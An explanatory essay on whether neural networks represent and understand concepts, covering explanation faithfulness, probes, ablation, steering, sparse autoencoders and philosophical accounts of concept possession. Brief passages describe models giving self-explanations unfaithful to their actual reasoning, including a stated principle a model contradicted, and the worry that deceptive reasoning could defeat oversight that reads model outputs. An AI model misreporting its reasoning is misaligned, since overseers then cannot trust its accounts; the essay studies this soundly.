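# Whether AI models can understand the concepts they represent and explain them

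## Background: learned categories, understanding and explanation

A trained machine-learning model sorts its inputs into categories. An image classifier separates cats from dogs, and a language model continues a sentence about Paris differently from a sentence about Rome. The model learns these categories from examples, not from definitions written by programmers, and they may not match the categories the programmers had in mind. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a model can understand such a category, and about what it would take for the model, or anyone studying the model, to explain the category.

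A well-known example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained it badly, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

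The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight outputs were correct, but the classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might depend on. After the students saw the same photographs with the most influential regions highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

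### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network performs many simple arithmetic operations in a fixed order. Its units, or neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in pixel values and the last gives a score for each label.

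The weights usually start as random numbers. Training runs examples through the network, compares each output with the correct label, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes those changes and repeats the process with more examples. This method, called gradient descent, does not favor zoologically relevant cues over others. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that a classifier can end up relying on features that define a category, on features that merely tend to go with it (including some that people never use), or on accidents of the data set. Snow was an accident of the data set that perfectly separated the 20 photographs.

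Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown." Researchers can read every weight and repeat every calculation exactly, but they typically still do not know how a network does its task.

Much of the research on this question studies activations. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input, so a single photograph has a different activation at each layer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained only the last step of their wolf classifier. They took activations from an early layer of Inception, a ready-made Google network, and fitted one weighted sum of those numbers.

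Language models apply the same methods to text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, and later rounds of training shape the style and content of the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "reasoning systems" that generate intermediate steps before a final answer, and those steps are also tokens. A language model can therefore produce sentences about its own workings, which the wolf classifier cannot, but next-token prediction does not guarantee that those sentences are true.

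### What it can mean to know a category

Someone who says that a model "knows what a wolf is" could mean any of these:

1. Some state inside the model varies with the category. Its activations differ between wolves and huskies.
2. The model uses that state. Changing the state would change the output.
3. The model grasps the category. It has a concept, meaning a category that a system can apply to new cases and combine with others in thought or inference.
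4. There is an account of the category in words, from the model or from somebody else.

A network's internal state can vary with a category while its output depends mostly on something else. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found this in networks that sort waterbirds from landbirds. In one version of their training images, every waterbird stood against water and every landbird against land. The network trained on these images did badly on mismatched pictures, with an accuracy of 38.4% for the worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the worst accuracy rose to 94%. The activations had contained good information about the bird, but the background had affected the output more. A wolf classifier could likewise represent the animal's shape in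 its activations and still base its answer on the snow.

The model did rely on the bird information once the background was gone. Some information can be read off a model's activations but has no effect on its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe (a small classifier that reads a category off activations) could accurately recover the count from the parts of the activation that belonged to the objects, but swapping those parts for others didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, though probes recovered little about the count. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar split in people. Researchers can decode what someone is looking at from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those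 parts predict how the person will categorise it.

To show that a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model's output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

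A model can use a feature without understanding the concept it represents. The wolf classifier relies on snow, so it correctly labels wolves in snow but labels a wolf on grass as a husky. The Texas feature seems closer to understanding, because when it was replaced with another state's feature, the model used the replacement in the rest of its inference and gave that state's capital. Even so, Hu and colleagues warn that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

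High accuracy does not establish that a model understands its subject. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, and his colleagues trained a model on street directions around Manhattan. Its routes were accurate 99% of the time, but the map the team reconstructed from them had invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonals through the grid. Vafa said there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for a model to understand something.

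A model could also grasp a concept, whatever that turns out to require, without being able to explain it. Suppose Ribeiro and colleagues had trained their classifier on wolves and huskies in every kind of surroundings, and it then passed the strictest possible test of grasp. It would still have only two possible outputs and no way to state how the animals differ. Conversely, a system could produce a good explanation without grasping the concept. An engineer could attach a text generator to the snow classifier, train it on zoologists' descriptions, and get "narrow muzzle, long legs" next to every picture of a wolf while the classifier still relied on snow to choose the label.

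### What counts as an explanation

That sentence about the muzzle looks like an explanation. To see what is wrong with it one needs a definition.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Drawing on philosophy and psychology, he argues that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why P happened rather than Q. P is called the fact and Q the foil, and the right answer depends on the foil. If a classifier uses snow to tell wolves from huskies, the snow explains why it output "wolf" rather than "husky". It output "wolf" rather than "polar bear" because "wolf" and "husky" are its only labels. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that the answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Pointing out that the photograph shows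 a furry animal with four legs doesn't explain why the output was "wolf" rather than "husky", because that would be equally true of a husky.

Woodward (1997) held that an explanation should answer "what if things had been different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them. Similarly, the animal's muzzle does not explain the snow classifier's output, because lengthening or shortening the muzzle would not change the output.

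We can combine the two into a working definition. To explain a model's output is to show why the model produced that output rather than another, and what it would have produced if things had been different.

The definition is hard to meet even in this simple case. "Because of the snow" and "because of the light area at the bottom" fit the 20 training photographs about equally well, but they imply different outputs for a photograph of a husky on white sand. If the output is "wolf", the explanation that mentions snow was too narrow, although 25 of the 27 students would have accepted it.

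Both halves of the definition have critics. *Explaining Explanations in AI* cites David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all explanation is contrastive and thinks older theories could account for it if it were. Miller reports a related view from Van Bouwel and Weber, that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, without a contrasting case in mind. Some philosophers object that Woodward's account would always favor the most detailed explanation, because more detail always answers more what-if questions. For example, a complete list of a neural network's weights determines its output for any input, but nobody would learn anything from reading it. The definition therefore needs to require that the recipient can use the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues include such a requirement, that an explanation respect the reader's limits.

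### Faithful, plausible and post hoc

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, both standard terms in the field. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. For the wolf classifier, "because of the muzzle" is plausible but unfaithful. "Because of the snow" is faithful, even though snow is a very bad reason to think an animal is a wolf. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it.

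They also argue that human opinion cannot test faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions does not test it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights contain no information about the model's reasoning. Similarly, the 27 students' change of mind shows that the highlighted pictures informed them, but not that the pictures were correct. The evidence for that comes from how Ribeiro and colleagues chose the training set and how the classifier behaved on the 60 further photographs.

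Faithfulness comes in degrees, because every explanation short of the full calculation leaves something out. It also depends on whether the explanation must match only the model's outputs or its intermediate steps as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the first behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness. Researchers have many tests for faithfulness but haven't settled on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, since the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

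"Post hoc" means "after the fact", and the field uses it in two ways. A post hoc method examines a model that already exists, as Ribeiro and colleagues' highlighting did, and its results may be faithful. A post hoc rationalisation is a reason given after the fact that justifies an output but did not cause it. Miller similarly distinguishes explanation from justification, which argues that a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how it was made. Timing does not reliably show whether a stated reason explains an output or only justifies it. A language model's reasoning text comes before its answer, yet *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately.

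### Explanations from outside and from the model itself

People produced the highlighted photographs by applying a tool to the model, which did not generate the explanation itself. Feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output, and mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reconstruct the model's internal steps, both work this way. A self-explanation, by contrast, is text that a language model generates about its own output.

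Self-explanations are easy to produce and read. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider them highly plausible but question whether they are faithful to how the model reached its answer. One reason they give is that a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. They also cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

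However, there is evidence that a model's explanations can help predict its answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 language models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer for a slightly different patient. Seeing the explanation removed between 11% and 37% of their errors, depending on the model. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. But about 5 to 15% of self-explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave as its principle that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

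*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a model trained to describe its own internal computations generally did better than a different model trained to describe them. Both results suggest privileged access, meaning information a system has about its own states that nobody could recover from its input alone. Mayne and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that explanations faithfully describe a model's inner steps, since an explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers by conveying the model's general leanings.

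People want explanations of either kind for several conflicting reasons. The usual one is trust, though in the wolf experiment the explanation was useful because it lowered trust. Miller notes that the person giving an explanation may care more about winning trust than about conveying the true cause, which gives them a motive to make it plausible at the expense of faithfulness.

Ribeiro and colleagues studied a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Their explanation method showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. People with no training in machine learning then improved it by using the explanations to find and remove irrelevant words.

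The safety concern is that a model might reason deceptively or towards a harmful end. Some oversight methods depend on reading what a model writes about its reasoning. Mayne and colleagues point out that these methods would give only an illusion of transparency if what the model writes were systematically unfaithful to its actual reasoning.

Explanations can also help scientists form hypotheses. A model trained on scientific data may have learned a regularity that no human has noticed, and Hu and colleagues see its internal mechanism as a source of precise hypotheses about the world. They insist on independent evidence before anyone believes those hypotheses, because a model can predict its data through a process very different from the one that generated the data. For example, the link between wolves and snow held in all 20 photographs because Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen them that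 way.

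## Representing a concept

Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The first, coactivation, is that the part is active when the input contains an instance of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's prediction. The part may be a single neuron, a group of neurons or a quantity calculated from them. In Newton's law of gravity, for example, the variable *m* represents mass, because a larger *m* gives a stronger predicted pull. Freiesleben adds that most models meet the conditions only approximately.

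The wolf classifier's weighted sum at least roughly meets both conditions for representing snow. It falls on the "wolf" side when there is snow, and it alone determines the label. It does not represent wolves, because it falls on the "husky" side for a wolf on grass.

If the activations that go into the sum also vary with the animal's muzzle, some pattern in them meets the first condition for muzzles but not the second. The two conditions require different methods to test.

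### Probes, ablation and steering

An activation $h$ with $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space. A direction in that space is another list of $d$ numbers, $\hat{w}$, scaled to have length 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives $h \cdot \hat{w}$, which measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

The methods below mostly assume that this one number encodes how strongly a concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, calls this the linear representation hypothesis and describes it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Well-documented exceptions include concepts that a network spreads over several interacting directions.

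To train a linear probe, researchers collect examples with and without the concept, run them through the model and record the activation at one layer. They then fit

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

adjusting $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for examples with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe also does well on new examples, the direction of $w$ coactivates with the concept. The probe's accuracy is no evidence of a functional role, because the model's output plays no part in fitting it.

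Ablation tests functional role. The researchers remove whatever part of the activation lies along the direction,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

and let the model finish its calculation from $h'$. They compare the change in output with the change from ablating random directions, since damage of any kind can affect a network.

Steering also tests functional role, but by adding instead of removing:

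$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Ablation shows whether the concept's usual effect disappears when the direction is removed, and steering shows whether the direction is enough to produce that effect. TCAV, a method Kim and colleagues published in 2018, combines a probe with small pushes of this kind. It showed, for example, that one image classifier relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines.

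### Readable but not used

A hypothetical wolf classifier has an activation of only two numbers. The first is 3 if the photograph shows snow and −3 if it does not. The second is 2 for a wolf's muzzle and −2 for a husky's, except in one photograph in a hundred, where the animal has turned away and the sign is wrong. The classifier multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0, adds the results, and outputs "wolf" if the total is above zero.

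| Photograph | Activation | Muzzle probe | Output | Output without muzzle direction | Output without snow direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | (3, 2) | wolf | wolf | wolf | husky |
| Wolf on grass | (−3, 2) | wolf | husky | husky | husky |
| Husky in snow | (3, −2) | husky | wolf | wolf | husky |
| Husky on grass | (−3, −2) | husky | husky | husky | husky |

A probe with $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = 0$ identifies the muzzle correctly 99% of the time. To ablate the probe's direction for the wolf on grass, we calculate $h \cdot \hat{w} = (-3 \times 0) + (2 \times 1) = 2$ and subtract $2 \times (0, 1)$, which leaves (−3, 0). The total stays at −3, so the output is still "husky". Steering along the muzzle direction doesn't change the output either, however large $\alpha$ is. Adding 5 to the original (−3, 2) along the snow direction gives (2, 2), and the output becomes "wolf".

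The probe can read the muzzle because the researcher fitted the probe's weights to find it. The classifier has different weights, and its weight for the muzzle is zero. Unused information like this is unsurprising in a real network, since an early layer may pass on much of the input, and a pretrained network such as Inception computes many things that a new task does not need.

A network may still use a concept even if ablating the concept's direction changes nothing, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows. Suppose a network writes the same quantity $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Ablation leaves $(0, y)$. If the rest of the network relies on the second copy, its output does not change, although it is using the concept. Training a new probe on the ablated activations can detect the remaining copy. In the tiny wolf classifier, a new probe would find nothing,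 provided that snow is equally common behind both animals, so there the unchanged output does show that the muzzle is unused.

Jiang ran this check on small networks that had learned to track something, such as the number of open brackets at each point in a string. After ablation, new probes almost always matched the original accuracy (0.988 against 0.987, for example). In some bracket-counting networks, ablating one direction reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, even though a new probe could still read the bracket depth perfectly. A large drop in task accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network depended on the concept, because it may have depended only on one particular copy of it.

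Jiang's better test removes directions one at a time until no linear probe does better than chance, then compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random directions. In one pretrained model that judged whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, ablating a single direction had lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but removing the whole set eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy. The test still covers only what a linear probe can find, so a concept encoded in a more complicated way could remain after the directions are removed.

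### Single neurons or many

The simplest way for a network to represent a concept would be with a single neuron. In 2017, Bau and colleagues looked for such neurons with a method called network dissection. Their units were channels, each of which applies the same small filter across the whole image. They compared the area where each unit was most active with regions that people had labeled as airplanes, grass, wheels and so on. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by both. Many units scored above a set threshold for some concept, and the scores fell when the researchers mixed the units together, so the match was not random.

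Freiesleben finds the details much less impressive. A unit counted as matching a concept at an overlap of only 4%, and even the best units shown reached only about 30%. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit in ResNet, the network with the most matches, while up to 37 units matched "airplane". The scores also measure only coactivation. When the same group later removed units, the network's accuracy on the affected class dropped by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

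Freiesleben takes the small drops as evidence that the units do not represent those concepts. The drops are evidence against one unit per concept. But if 37 units all carry information about airplanes, removing one should do little harm, and the 37 might still represent airplanes together. He expects that removing all 37 would also make little difference, which would be evidence against their representing airplanes together, but this is a guess, not an experimental result.

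Another method, activation maximisation, generates an image that makes a chosen neuron as active as possible. Olah and colleagues ran it three times on the same neuron with slightly different settings, and people could make out cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies in the images. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. Leavitt and Morcos found that a network can perform better when its training discourages neurons from specialising in one class, so it does not need a neuron for each category to do well.

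A popular explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but when $d$ is large, it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts represented by these directions interfere with each other only slightly if few of them are present in any one input. Each neuron then contributes to many concepts, and each concept involves many neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is unproven in large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its concepts.

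Concepts may also be spread across layers. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, cites an experiment in which Yosinski and colleagues reused the middle layers of one network in another. Results were worse when only some of the consecutive layers were kept fixed during the new training than when all of them were, which suggests that the layers had come to depend on one another.

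In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede goes further and argues that a trained network does represent its subject as a whole, as a highly simplified scientific model does, but that the evidence doesn't justify assigning meanings to its individual units, layers or weights. That seems right for single units. The evidence for directions is better, because researchers have changed what models do by steering along them, and interventions like the swap of Texas for California had the effect one would expect from the concept's name.

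### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find a network's directions without a list of concepts. The autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns each activation $h$ into a longer list $z$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

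The function $f$ sets negative values to zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the strength of one "feature", and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is that feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the activation and its copy. The second is a sparsity penalty: it adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The result is a large dictionary of directions (often 32 times as many as the activation has numbers) from which the autoencoder uses only a few for each input.

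This training tests neither of Freiesleben's conditions, since the loss involves neither concepts nor the model's output. It supplies candidates. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and give it a name, which is a check of coactivation, and they can test its functional role by steering along $d_i$ or by ablating a set $S$ of features:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$$

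Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used this formula to examine a probe for truth. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false. They ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by how well each lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how much a small change in each would shift the model between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would have given fewer than one.

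Ablating features near the top of both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller, 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablating the shared features did not make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and four went the other way. The 6% shows that the model depended little on the features that ranked high only for the probe, but, as in Jiang's point about copies, it may have used the same information elsewhere.

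It is hard to tell whether the features are the network's own, because nobody has a list of a real network's concepts to check them against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, the autoencoders captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four kinds recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

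The same researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random. The altered versions scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the model's behavior through features. In one version, the directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which left room for learning, so the comparison is slightly weaker than it seems. Even so, it shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

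Other work supports this. Barez and colleagues report that training the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points often gives dictionaries that share fewer than half their features. They also describe "absorption", in which a feature for words that start with S fails to respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" responds instead. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that autoencoders learn incorrect features if researchers set the number of active features wrongly, and that simple correlations between concepts are enough to cause this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two autoencoders can perform similarly without having learned the same features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), both probes and sparse autoencoders failed on new combinations of concepts, because a concept that looked like a straight direction in familiar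 combinations no longer did in new ones.

Barez and colleagues recommend treating an autoencoder's features as one workable approximation among several. Some trust in an individual feature is still justified if ablating it removes the concept from the model's answers, activating it adds the concept, and neither changes much else.

### Human and non-human categories

The directions a network uses need not match any category people have. A common test case is the adversarial example, an input with a small change that causes a model to make a mistake. In a famous one, a classifier labels a picture as a panda, then labels it as a gibbon after researchers add noise too faint for people to see. The output depends on something in the noise that a person wouldn't use to recognise a gibbon.

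Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many of the features responsible for this reliably predict the right label on both training images and new ones, although people don't use them. Their argument challenged the earlier view that networks learn mostly faulty categories. Freiesleben illustrates the argument with a network that tells sweaters from shoes by a fine texture typical of sweaters. People ignore the texture, probably because the shape is easier to see from a distance. Snow behind a wolf is less reliable, because it stops predicting the right label when the photographs come from somewhere else.

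There is also evidence that networks learn human categories. Kim and colleagues' fire-engine result is one example, and they also found that a classifier associated aprons with women. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task and get good results with little data, which would not work if the network had learned only accidental patterns in its first data set. That success alone can't show whether the reusable features are human ones. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human categories, and speculates that there are many more useful categories that people do not use than ones they do.

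Nobody knows what proportion of a network's categories match human ones, and the methods for finding them favour those that do. Probes and TCAV need labelled examples, so they cannot find a category that nobody can label. A sparse autoencoder can produce a direction for such a category, but a researcher then has to look for a familiar theme in the inputs that activate it most strongly. The researcher may find no theme and set the direction aside, or find one that covers only part of the pattern. Barez and colleagues count these machine-specific categories as concepts if the network can reuse them across contexts, and say that researchers have barely explored them.

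### Who says it is an airplane?

Räz argues that even when a unit seems to match a human category, it is hard to tell which concept it represents. Bau and colleagues reported that a network trained to classify scenes had learned the concept "airplane" because airplanes help to identify airfields and hangars. People, not the network, supplied that word after comparing the active regions with a fixed list of labels, and the best match may be wrong if the right label is not on the list. Letting people inspect the regions without a list does not solve the problem, because one region fits many descriptions. For example, Räz writes that the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where we see a plane.

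The same problem affects probes. Researchers define the concept by a set of examples, and any set of examples fits more than one concept. If the only orange objects in the set are basketballs, a probe for "basketball" may detect the color orange instead.

Räz suggests two partial remedies. If independent methods, such as TCAV and image generation, identify the same concept, they are less likely to both be wrong in the same way. Researchers could also build artificial data sets that label the intermediate parts (fur, paws, wings) as well as the final classes, which would give them more control over what each example means. Räz does not think either remedy would fully settle the matter, and agreement between methods is weak evidence if they all rely on the same ambiguous pictures.

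In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish two meanings of "feature", the vehicle (the part of the network that does the representing) and the content (what it represents). Räz's objection concerns content. Researchers can use ablation and steering to establish that a unit plays a definite part in recognising hangars before they name it. Williams and colleagues also deny that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention. One could judge names by the same standard. "Airplane" and "shiny tube" lead to different predictions about a polished pipeline and a matt black glider, so researchers can show the network images of both objects and keep the name that better predicts the unit's response.

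This reply works against any particular rival, but there will always be others that no one has tested. The problem is a reason to be cautious about names, but it isn't unique to networks. Räz takes it from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who raised it about human language. A stranger's word that we translate as "rabbit" might mean something slightly different and still fit all the evidence of how it is used.

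## Having a concept or only a substitute for it

If a unit meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing airplanes, that shows only what the unit does in one prediction task. A person who has the concept can use it in tasks nobody prepared them for, such as considering whether an airplane could land on a frozen lake. Philosophers had already asked how much of this an animal must be able to do before we credit it with a concept, and they have applied their answers to networks.

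### Modest criteria

Philosophers have traditionally tied concepts to language, while psychologists attribute them to many animals. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Camp (2009) identifies systematic recombination as what the two uses share. She imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third dog as a threat. The first dog seems to represent the individuals separately from the roles, since it can assign one role to different dogs and different roles to one dog.

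For Camp, having a concept also requires some independence from the present stimulus. An animal that can represent food at a distant place, and reach it by a route it has never taken, is not just reacting to what is in front of it. The philosopher Quilty-Dunn rejects this condition. In his view a concept is a representation of a certain sort, and having one does not in principle require any particular ability. If he is right, tests of behaviour can provide evidence that an animal or a model has a concept, but cannot define what having one is.

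Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts*, started from a parrot called Alex. He could tell the psychologist Irene Pepperberg in what respect two objects were the same or different, such as colour or shape, even when the objects and colours were new to the test. Newen and Bartels concluded that having one concept requires a "minimal semantic net" of others. To have the concept red, an animal needs a concept of at least one contrasting colour and at least two contrasting concepts of another kind, such as round and square, which combine with the colours but not with each other. It must also represent red stably across many objects and be able to pick out an object's colour even when nothing makes the colour stand out.

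The wolf classifier fails this test for snow, because it has no contrasting kinds of ground cover, and nothing to combine with snow.

Concepts must also be open to revision yet fairly stable, so that the dog's "threat" is the same from one encounter to the next. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), the philosopher Florian Boge illustrates revision with an example from Gadi Singer of Intel Labs. Biology students may begin a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics". Their concept becomes richer as they learn about prions or the effects of diabetes on certain cells and connect it to other concepts.

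### Accounts that ask for more

Some philosophers would deny that Alex had any concepts. Robert Brandom often compares parrots to thermostats because a parrot can say "red" at the right moment without grasping what follows from something being red. *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot* (2020) disputes the comparison. Donald Davidson argued that a creature needs the concept of a belief before it can have beliefs. Newen and Bartels reply that this would require a creature to have a concept of a concept before it could have any concepts. They set a weaker condition, that the animal can detect some of its own mistakes in telling one category from another.

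On other accounts, having a concept requires consciousness. John Searle and others have argued that an unconscious state can be about something only because it is somehow connected to conscious states. Boge adds that conscious imagery sometimes performs part of a concept's function. For example, someone might picture a triangle, vary the lengths of its sides, and see that its angles must always add up to the same total, without being able to put the reason into words.

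Boge sees little evidence that present networks are conscious, but his main argument does not depend on this. A demanding enough definition of a concept would rule out concepts in networks without anyone examining a network, so he asks whether networks have concepts in the modest sense.

### Boge's argument

Boge argues that networks have functional concept proxies. A colleague who votes for you at a meeting is your proxy there, but can't do the rest of your job. Similarly, an internal structure is a functional concept proxy for a set of tasks $T$ if it plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in $T$, but fails to in at least one task outside $T$. The definition is permissive enough that Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", though only because engineers built it in. He is interested in deep networks because they develop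 proxies without engineers building them in.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We should credit a system with a concept only if doing so is the most fruitful way to explain its successes and failures.
2. Some structures in deep networks do a concept's causal work in certain tasks.
3. A real concept has links to other meaningful representations, and can gain new ones.
4. When the task changes slightly, networks make mistakes which suggest that these links are missing, or that they lead to something meaningless.
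5. Learned correlations among pixels or other numbers explain both the successes and the mistakes equally well.
6. We should therefore credit the networks with proxies and not with concepts.

Good evidence supports premise 2. In 2018, Bau and colleagues found units in a picture-generating network that matched trees. The more of these units they ablated, the fewer trees the pictures contained. Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict the position of a pendulum, forcing all its information through three units. One unit came to track the pendulum's damping and another the spring constant in its equation, while the third was barely active. In a particle-physics experiment, Chang and colleagues reweighted their data so that a new particle's mass no longer distinguished the events they wanted from the background. In one of two simulated scenarios, this alone reduced the network's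 performance to chance.

For premise 4, Boge returns to the picture generator. Some of its bedroom images contained vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, which Bau and colleagues removed by ablating the units responsible. A person would never learn that smudges belong with beds. Boge argues that if the network had a semantic net, it would connect beds to meaningless blobs, so it is more plausible that the network had learned only which pixels tend to occur together.

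This example is weaker than he suggests. A painter with a leaking brush may leave smudges on a picture of a bed without thinking that beds have smudges. Buckner, a philosopher who defends a more generous view of networks, describes a similar defect in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). Early picture generators produced checkerboard patterns, which researchers traced to an interaction between the network's settings and the statistics of its data. The smudges may have a similar origin. Bau and colleagues could also improve the pictures by switching off the smudge units, which suggests that the smudges were not essential to how the network represented a bed.

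Boge's other evidence comes from adversarial examples, such as the altered image of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. Researchers can train a classifier to withstand one kind of alteration, but it will probably still fail on others, such as simulated snow or fog. Heavier snow hides more of the object but is not generally more likely to cause a mistake. Boge compares the classifier to a police officer who lets a wanted man pass because the man is wearing a little make-up. We wouldn't explain the officer's mistake by saying that he had an alien concept of the man.

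That is better evidence, because it concerns recognition, which any concept of a panda should support. The physics networks' failure, by contrast, is hypothetical. Boge expects that they would fail if a task required them to connect mass with particles scattering and decaying, which is very plausible.

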